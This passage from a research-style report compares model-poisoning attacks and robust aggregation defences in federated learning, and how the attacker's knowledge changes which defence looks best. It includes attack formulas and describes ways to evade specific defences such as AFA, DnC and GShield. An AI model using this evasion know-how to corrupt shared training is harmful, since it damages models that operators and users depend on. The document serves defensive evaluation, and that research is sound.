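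Random sampling also produces rounds with more compromised clients than the server expects. In the experiment above, three or more of the ten picked clients would be compromised in about 31 per cent of rounds. If trimmed mean drops only two values from each end, the third malicious value stays in the average, and it can be as large as the attacker likes. The attacker doesn't need to see benign updates to exploit this. The loss of only 14 points under trimmed mean suggests that the tested attack did not exploit it, or that the server dropped as many values from each end as there were malicious clients.

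Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied how large a sample must be to avoid a malicious majority. If a share $\beta$ of all clients is compromised and training lasts $T$ rounds, they prove that the following sample size keeps malicious clients in the minority in every round with probability at least $p$:

$$\hat n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\bigl(4T/(1-p)\bigr)}{D(\tfrac12,\beta)}\right\rceil + 2, \qquad D(\tfrac12,\beta)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)} .$$

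For 500 rounds and $p=0.99$, the formula gives a sample size of 26 clients if a tenth of all clients are compromised, and 57 if a fifth are. These sizes are sufficient, but a smaller sample may work in practice. In a FEMNIST experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them compromised, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients.

### Ten compromised clients among 10,000

These problems largely disappear when the attacker controls a tiny share of the clients. Suppose ten of 10,000 clients are compromised and the server samples 50 per round. The probability that it picks at least one of the ten is about

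$$1-\left(1-\frac{50}{10{,}000}\right)^{10}\approx 4.9\%,$$

and the probability that it picks two or more is about 0.1 per cent. In 1,000 rounds, the attacker can expect to submit an update in about 49 rounds and to have two or more clients in only one of them. By the formula above, a sample of just seven clients would be enough to avoid a malicious majority throughout those 1,000 rounds with 99 per cent probability.

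Seeing the benign updates would not give the attacker more chances to submit a poisoned update, because the server picks no compromised client in 95 per cent of rounds. When the server does pick one, an attacker who can use all ten datasets already knows almost as much as one with full knowledge, if the data are iid.

A single malicious update also has little effect on some aggregation rules, whatever the attacker knows. Suppose trimmed mean drops one value from each end. If the malicious value is extremely low, the server drops it instead of the lowest honest value, but still drops the highest honest value. With normally distributed values, this shifts the result by about 0.05 standard deviations. The average of 50 honest updates ordinarily varies by about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly three times as much. Krum is more vulnerable because it can select the one malicious update as the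 whole aggregate.

On average, about 19 clean rounds pass between malicious updates, which gives the model time to recover. Fang and colleagues tested less frequent attacks by poisoning only a random fraction of rounds with median aggregation. The attacker had partial knowledge, and the error rate rose with the fraction of rounds it poisoned. This fits the small losses in the production-scale experiments, where the attacker rarely got to send an update.

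An attacker with 20 per cent of the clients, as in most tests, would control 2,000 devices in this system, and several of them would take part in almost every round.

### Noise added for privacy

When clients add noise to their updates before sending them, local differential privacy sets a formal limit on what an update can reveal. If $x$ and $x'$ are two datasets that differ in one example, a randomised procedure $M$ must satisfy

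$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

for every possible output $y$. A smaller privacy budget $\epsilon$ means more noise and stronger privacy.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) compares attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with global knowledge knows how many benign clients there are and intercepts their noisy updates. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the number of benign clients but not their updates, and an attacker with local knowledge knows neither. The last two have partial knowledge as this report has used the term so far.

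The experiments covered three privacy methods, using 20 clients, nearly iid data and three image datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10). In LDPSGD, clients limit the length of each gradient and add normally distributed noise. PrivateFL does the same and also gives each client a private layer that adjusts its input data. LDP-FL replaces each parameter with one of two values, chosen at random so that the average equals the original value. At $\epsilon=1$, a parameter halfway between the centre and the top of its range $[-r,r]$ becomes $+2.16r$ with probability 62 per cent and $-2.16r$ otherwise.

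With local knowledge, the attacker only trains models to make more errors. With partial knowledge, it also uses an estimate $\theta_{\text{est}}$ of the honest model. To move a plain average of $N$ models to a harmful target $\theta_{\text{target}}$, its $m$ clients each send

$$\theta_{\text{mal}}=\frac{N\theta_{\text{target}}-(N-m)\theta_{\text{est}}}{m}.$$

When two of the 20 clients were malicious and also added noise, and no robust aggregation rule was used, the partial-knowledge attack produced an error rate 23 points higher on average than the local-knowledge attack. On FashionMNIST with LDPSGD, the error rate was 22 per cent without an attack, 56 per cent with local knowledge and 90 per cent with partial knowledge. But the partial-knowledge attack also sends much larger updates. An attacker who didn't know the number of clients could guess a large multiplier instead, at least in LDPSGD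 and PrivateFL, which do not restrict the values a client sends.

With global knowledge, the attacker trains a harmful model but keeps it within limits calculated from the intercepted updates. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker keeps the model as close to the centre of the benign updates as the nearest benign one. Against trimmed mean, the attacker keeps each parameter within the range of benign values left after removing the extremes. The table gives error rates on FashionMNIST with three of the 20 clients compromised. For each local and partial attack, it shows the stronger version. The study gives only approximate results for global knowledge.

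| Method and rule | No attack | Local | Partial | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, Multi-Krum | 22.4 | 30.6 | 22.5 | over 60 |
| PrivateFL, Multi-Krum | 22.2 | 23.4 | 22.3 | over 60 |
| LDPSGD, trimmed mean | 22.2 | 32.1 | 38.7 | over 50 |
| PrivateFL, trimmed mean | 22.3 | 55.5 | 55.6 | over 50 |

The gap under Multi-Krum is large, but only the global-knowledge attack was designed to evade Multi-Krum. An attacker could calculate similar limits from its own clients' noisy updates, but the study did not test this. Under trimmed mean with PrivateFL, attackers who saw no benign updates did about as well as the global-knowledge attack once their clients stopped adding noise.

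Noise may even make it less important to see the benign updates. The attacker can compute its own clients' honest updates without noise, so the noise does not make its estimate of the honest average less accurate. The noise also spreads out the benign updates, which leaves more room for a malicious one. Suppose two of 20 iid clients are compromised and the noise has three times the standard deviation of the natural differences between honest updates. Under the Min-Max condition, the attacker can then achieve about 95 per cent of the shift possible with full knowledge, compared with 69 per cent without noise.

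The study's results on privacy budgets are consistent with the idea that noise helps attackers. At $\epsilon=0.75$, an attacker with 5 to 10 per cent of the clients could severely damage LDPSGD and PrivateFL, even under robust aggregation rules. However, noise also harms training directly. LDP-FL remained stable at $\epsilon=0.674$ but failed to converge at 0.673, with an error rate of about 89 per cent. The study reports error rates, not the increase caused by each attack, so some of the apparent vulnerability at small budgets may come from the noise alone.

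## How the assumption changes which defence looks best

Researchers use robustness scores to choose between defences, whether they want the scores to show the worst case or to predict the damage in a real deployment. That choice can depend on what the attacker in the test knows, because extra knowledge can hurt some defences more than others. In the published results, the ranking of defences sometimes changes completely, and knowing the aggregation rule can change it more than seeing the benign updates does.

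### Adaptive federated averaging

Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) is the clearest example. In each round, the server computes a weighted average of the updates and measures each update's cosine similarity to it, which is how closely their directions match. It drops updates whose similarity is outside a range calculated from the mean, median and standard deviation of all the similarities. The server lowers a client's weight when it drops that client's update, and otherwise raises the weight or leaves it unchanged.

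Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked AFA with AlexNet trained on CIFAR10 and 20 per cent of clients compromised. The table gives the impact, in percentage points, of their strongest attack at each level of knowledge.

| Benign updates | Aggregation rule | Strongest attack | All 50 clients take part | Server picks 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Known | Tailored to AFA | 47.0 | 41.4 |
| Not seen | Known | Tailored to AFA | 46.8 | 36.7 |
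| Seen | Unknown | Min-Max | 31.5 | 3.8 |
| Not seen | Unknown | Min-Max | 22.2 | 3.6 |

When all clients take part, seeing the benign updates adds only 0.2 points to the impact of an attacker who already knows the aggregation rule, while learning the rule adds 15.5 points for an attacker who already sees the updates. When clients are sampled, learning the rule raises the impact from under 4 points to about 40. On VGG11 with all clients taking part, both kinds of knowledge matter. If an attacker has both, removing only the benign updates reduces the impact by 14.0 points, and removing only the rule reduces it by 20.4.

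This is probably because AFA compares updates by cosine similarity, which ignores their length. Min-Max limits the distance between the malicious update and the benign ones, which AFA never checks, so the perturbation is smaller than it needs to be. In the tailored attack, the attacker runs AFA locally and searches for the largest perturbation at which AFA still keeps the malicious updates. Even the best-informed attacker in this test did not know the weight AFA had given each client and assumed all the weights were equal. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr expect the attack to do more damage with the true weights.

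### Seven rules and four attackers

The next table compares AFA with six other rules on CIFAR10, using AlexNet and with all clients taking part. It gives the accuracy, in per cent, after the most damaging attack available at each level of knowledge. The attacks available to an attacker who knows the rule include Min-Max and Min-Sum. The leave-one-out filter is the defence by Fang and colleagues that discards clients whose contributions make the model worse. Here it is built on trimmed mean.

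| Rule | No attack | Both known | Rule only | Updates only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 30.8 | 32.3 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Median | 65.5 | 24.6 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 26.1 | 29.0 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 21.3 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 25.8 |
| AFA | 66.8 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| Leave-one-out filter | 66.8 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 23.4 | 23.3 |

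AFA ranks first against an attacker who knows neither the rule nor the benign updates, but fifth against one who knows the rule. Each figure comes from three runs, so the differences between median, trimmed mean and Bulyan, which are mostly a few points, could be chance, but AFA's fall of 25 points is far too large to be. With sampling, AFA again ranks first against the least informed attacker, at 62.6 per cent, but it drops to 24.8 per cent against the best-informed attacker, where trimmed mean leads with 50.9 per cent.

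AFA ranks first on Purchase and MNIST against all four attackers, so the ranking of defences does not always depend on the attacker. On FEMNIST, even the least informed attacker cuts AFA's accuracy from 84.6 to 10.6 per cent. An operator with data like FEMNIST's would learn more from testing defences on similar data than from working out what the attacker knows.

Knowing the rule helps an attacker much less against the five standard rules (Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean and median) than against AFA. Across the 20 iid comparisons of the standard rules with all clients taking part, it adds an average of 1.8 points for an attacker who cannot see the benign updates. An attacker who already knows the rule gains a similar amount, 2.1 points, from seeing the updates. Against AFA, knowing the rule without seeing the updates adds an average of 8.7 points under the same conditions.

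The figure for the leave-one-out filter is 47 points, but this is misleading. The attack that defeats the filter sends arbitrarily large vectors, and an attacker could easily try that first without knowing anything about the filter.

An attacker can also learn about the server's aggregation rule by experiment. The server normally uses the same rule throughout training, so the attacker can try attacks tailored to different rules and check after each one whether the global model gets worse on the attacker's own data. Robustness measured against an attacker who doesn't know the rule may therefore not last, which is a good reason to assume the attacker knows it, even when they cannot see the benign updates.

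### DnC and the opposite pattern

DnC (divide-and-conquer), which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed after seeing how their attacks got past the other rules, works in four steps.

1. The server picks some coordinates at random, 10,000 in the experiments, and ignores the rest of each update, because the next step would be too expensive for a million parameters.
2. It subtracts the average $\mu$ from the shortened updates and finds the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, along which they vary most.
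3. It gives each update the score $s_i = \langle u_i-\mu,\,v\rangle^2$ and discards the $c\,m$ updates with the highest scores. The operator sets the constant $c$, which was 1 in the iid experiments.
4. It can repeat this with other random coordinates, and then averages the full updates that survived every time. The experiments used a single pass.

In the earlier example with five clients, DnC removes the crude update $(-10,-10)$ and returns the honest average, $(1.75, 1.75)$. But it keeps the careful update $(1.5, 0.2)$. In that case the five updates vary most in the second coordinate, where honest client C is further from the average than E is. C scores 2.4 and E scores 1.6, so the server discards C and returns $(1.88, 1.05)$. An attacker can therefore avoid removal when an honest client has unusual data.

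When honest clients are alike, DnC can detect much smaller shifts than Krum can. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the updates is malicious and neither the honest nor the malicious updates have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr prove that the projections separate the two groups if their means are at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{6/\epsilon}$$

apart, which is $5.5\sigma$ when a fifth are malicious. An attack that shifts each of 10,000 coordinates by $z\sigma$ moves the mean by $100z\sigma$, so in theory a $z$ of 0.055 is enough for detection. By the earlier calculation, Krum would accept a $z$ of 1.23 from ten compromised clients out of 50. Honest noise spreads over all the directions, while a coordinated shift adds up along one. The result is about whole distributions, and a server with only 50 updates will miss some larger shifts.

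The experiments on iid data are consistent with this. With DnC, AlexNet kept 61.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10 against a fully informed attacker using an attack designed for DnC, twice as much as with Multi-Krum. On MNIST the lead is negligible, with 94.3 per cent for DnC and 94.0 for AFA. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report 90.7 for the best older rule, but they appear to have subtracted AFA's drop in accuracy from the median rule's accuracy.

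FEMNIST gives very different results. Without an attack, DnC reaches 86.6 per cent. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points.

| Attack on DnC | Benign updates seen | Not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the attacks tailored to other rules | 48.1 | 12.7 |
| Min-Max | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Min-Sum | 79.3 | 11.7 |
| Designed for DnC | 78.6 | 10.2 |

With DnC, an attacker who sees the benign updates can reduce the model's accuracy to 7.3 per cent, while one who doesn't leaves it with at least 73.9 per cent. The corresponding figures for trimmed mean are 57.0 and 61.5 per cent, so DnC is 50 points worse than trimmed mean in a full-knowledge test and 12 points better in a partial-knowledge one. Knowing that the server uses DnC doesn't help the attacker, because Min-Sum, which isn't designed for DnC, does slightly more damage than the attack that is. Against AFA on CIFAR10, however, the attacker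 gained from knowing the aggregation rule but hardly at all from seeing the benign updates.

The choice of attack matters as much here as the attacker's knowledge. DnC kept 72.8 per cent accuracy against Min-Max even when the attacker saw all the benign updates, so it would have looked safe if Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had tested only that attack.

The gap between the two attackers also depends on a detail of the defence. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr added resampling, an existing method that mixes the clients' updates before filtering to make them more alike, DnC failed against both attackers. The strongest attack had an impact of 80.5 points with access to the benign updates and 79.1 without it, so the gap shrank from 67 points to about one.

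### What recent papers tell the reader about the attacker

Three recent defences illustrate how differently papers now handle these assumptions, though three papers cannot represent the whole field.

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds are free of attackers. The server uses those rounds to learn how similar honest updates normally are, and later drops clients whose similarity is unusual. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) proposes CRAFT, in which the server compresses every update, measures what the compression changed, and gives less weight to clients whose updates respond differently from the majority's. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server already knows a few honest clients. The server reduces all updates to two dimensions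 and keeps those that cluster around the known honest ones.

| Test | Malicious clients | Does the attacker see benign updates? | Does it know the rule? | Does the attack adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShield | 5 to 25% | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| CRAFT, main tests | 9 of 25 | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| CRAFT, adaptive test | 9 of 25 | Not stated | Yes | Only in its strength |
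| EnCAgg, main tests | Up to 10% or 60% | No, only updates from its own data | No | No |
| EnCAgg, adaptive test | 10% or 60% | Yes, all or some | Yes | Yes |

The attacker in the GShield tests needs no knowledge of other clients, because it only relabels one class of its own training examples as another. On a dataset of network traffic, with 25 per cent of clients malicious and five clean rounds, the model defended by GShield still recognised 77 per cent of the attacked class, compared with less than 1 per cent under Krum, trimmed mean, median and FLAME. This is a strong result against label swapping, but GShield examines only the last layer of each update. An attacker who knew this could presumably send a normal last layer and put the malicious changes in the other layers. Sameera and colleagues do not test such an attack.

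Shome and Eiers say that malicious clients may coordinate and may know the global model, but they don't say whether those clients see benign updates. Some of their six attacks use the mean or spread of honest updates, and it is unclear whether these statistics come from all the honest clients or only from data on the malicious ones. The difference is probably small with iid data but would matter much more with non-iid data.

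CRAFT has the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 combinations of dataset and attack, but DnC beats it in all six that use Purchase. None of these attacks adapts to either rule, so this ranking is against attackers who don't know the rule. The ranking also depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR10, Krum has the highest accuracy of the seven rules under PoisonedFL but falls to chance accuracy under Min-Sum.

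### Attacks that adapt to the defence

In the adaptive test of CRAFT, the attacker sends a benign reference update plus a harmful vector in a fixed direction. It runs CRAFT on several strengths of this vector and picks the one that moves the final aggregate most. This attack does about as much damage as the ordinary one on CIFAR10 and Purchase, and more on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker can't change the vector's direction, so this tests only a small part of what someone who knew CRAFT could do. DnC and the other rules did not face an equivalent attack.

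Zhang and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker that knows EnCAgg and sees all or some of the benign updates. It keeps its update close to the benign ones in the two dimensions that the server examines and hides the harm in the rest. It cannot hide very much there, because the server picks the two directions in which the updates vary most, and a large shared perturbation would become one of them.

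With 60 per cent of clients malicious, this attack lowers EnCAgg's accuracy from 98.6 to 94.7 per cent, while Min-Max lowers it to 97.8. The loss is about five times as large, but still small. The attacker gained the rule, the benign updates and a better method together, so we cannot tell which of these caused the larger loss. Zhang and colleagues do not name the dataset for this test, but the accuracies fit only MNIST, since no rule exceeded 82.1 per cent on CIFAR10 even without an attack. We still do not know how EnCAgg would perform against an adaptive attacker on harder data.

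They also ran the attack against seven other aggregation rules, the best of which kept accuracy at 76.1 per cent. The ranking is unfair because they built the attack to get past EnCAgg. Under plain averaging, the attack left the model with 73.1 per cent accuracy, whereas another attack in the same study left it with 12.7 per cent.

### Two ways to choose the wrong defence

Testing against too strong an attacker can make a designer reject a rule that would have been good enough. DnC on FEMNIST fails completely in a full-knowledge test, yet it is the best rule in the study when attackers can't see the benign updates. Tests that give the attacker too many clients can also make a designer reject rules that need little computation, such as norm-bounding. It lost at most one point in the production-scale experiments, where the attacker controlled a realistic share of the clients.

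Rejecting an adequate rule can add computation or reduce accuracy even if nobody attacks. CRAFT increases the server's computation time on CIFAR10 from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds per round. In the EnCAgg experiments without an attack, median reached 62.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10 and plain averaging reached 82.0, so an operator who chose median for safety would lose about 20 points in every training run.

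The opposite mistake is to approve a rule after testing it only against weak attacks. Before 2021, a designer might have tested the leave-one-out filter on MNIST against *A Little Is Enough* and the attack by Fang and colleagues, and found that its accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. Arbitrarily large vectors reduce the filter's accuracy by 84.2 points, to the level of random guessing. Against the same two attacks on CIFAR10, AFA would have ranked first among the seven rules, with 59.8 per cent accuracy.

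In both examples, the older attacks had access to every benign update, and Fang's attack also used the aggregation rule, so full knowledge did not prevent the mistake.

Approving a weak rule is usually the worse mistake, because it can ruin the model. An operator can limit the damage from an untargeted attack by testing each new global model on trusted data and going back to an earlier version when accuracy falls. This protects the old model but does not let training continue, and it does little against a backdoor.

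### A test that reports each level of knowledge

A single score cannot both show a designer the worst case and help an operator estimate a particular risk. Reporting results separately for the four combinations of knowledge would let each of them use the relevant result. A test that reports results this way would need the following.

- **The same conditions for all four attackers.** Every attacker starts from the same initial model and faces the same data split, compromised clients and sequence of sampled clients. The tester then repeats the whole comparison with new random choices, and at several shares of compromised clients, including one that the operator considers realistic.
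- **An exact description of what the attacker has.** "Partial knowledge" should say whether the attacker can use data from compromised clients that the server did not pick, and whether it receives the global model in every round. History-only attackers need a separate entry.
- **A label for each attack that adapts.** An attack adapts to a defence if the attacker uses that defence to choose its update, including any filters that run before or after the main rule. Every rule in a ranking should face an attack that adapts to it, not only the newest one. Better-informed attackers should also run all the attacks available to less informed ones.
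- **The spread over runs.** The report should give the difference between attackers within each matched run, and how much that difference varies. It should also include the accuracy without an attack and both the best and the final accuracy under attack.

The tester should choose the strongest attack on one set of runs and measure its damage on another, because picking the largest of several noisy results exaggerates the damage. The variation in the 2021 results suggests a standard error of about 2.6 points for an average of three runs. If Min-Max, Min-Sum and a tailored attack were all equally harmful, taking the best of three instead of the best of two would add about 0.7 points to the measured damage by chance. The average gain of 1.8 points from knowing a standard rule may therefore be partly an artefact, because the attacker who knows the rule has more attacks to choose from.

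With four levels of knowledge, four attacks and ten repetitions, this kind of test takes 160 training runs for each rule, dataset and share of compromised clients. A tester could avoid many of these runs by first trying every attack two or three times at each level, then repeating only the strongest one or two.
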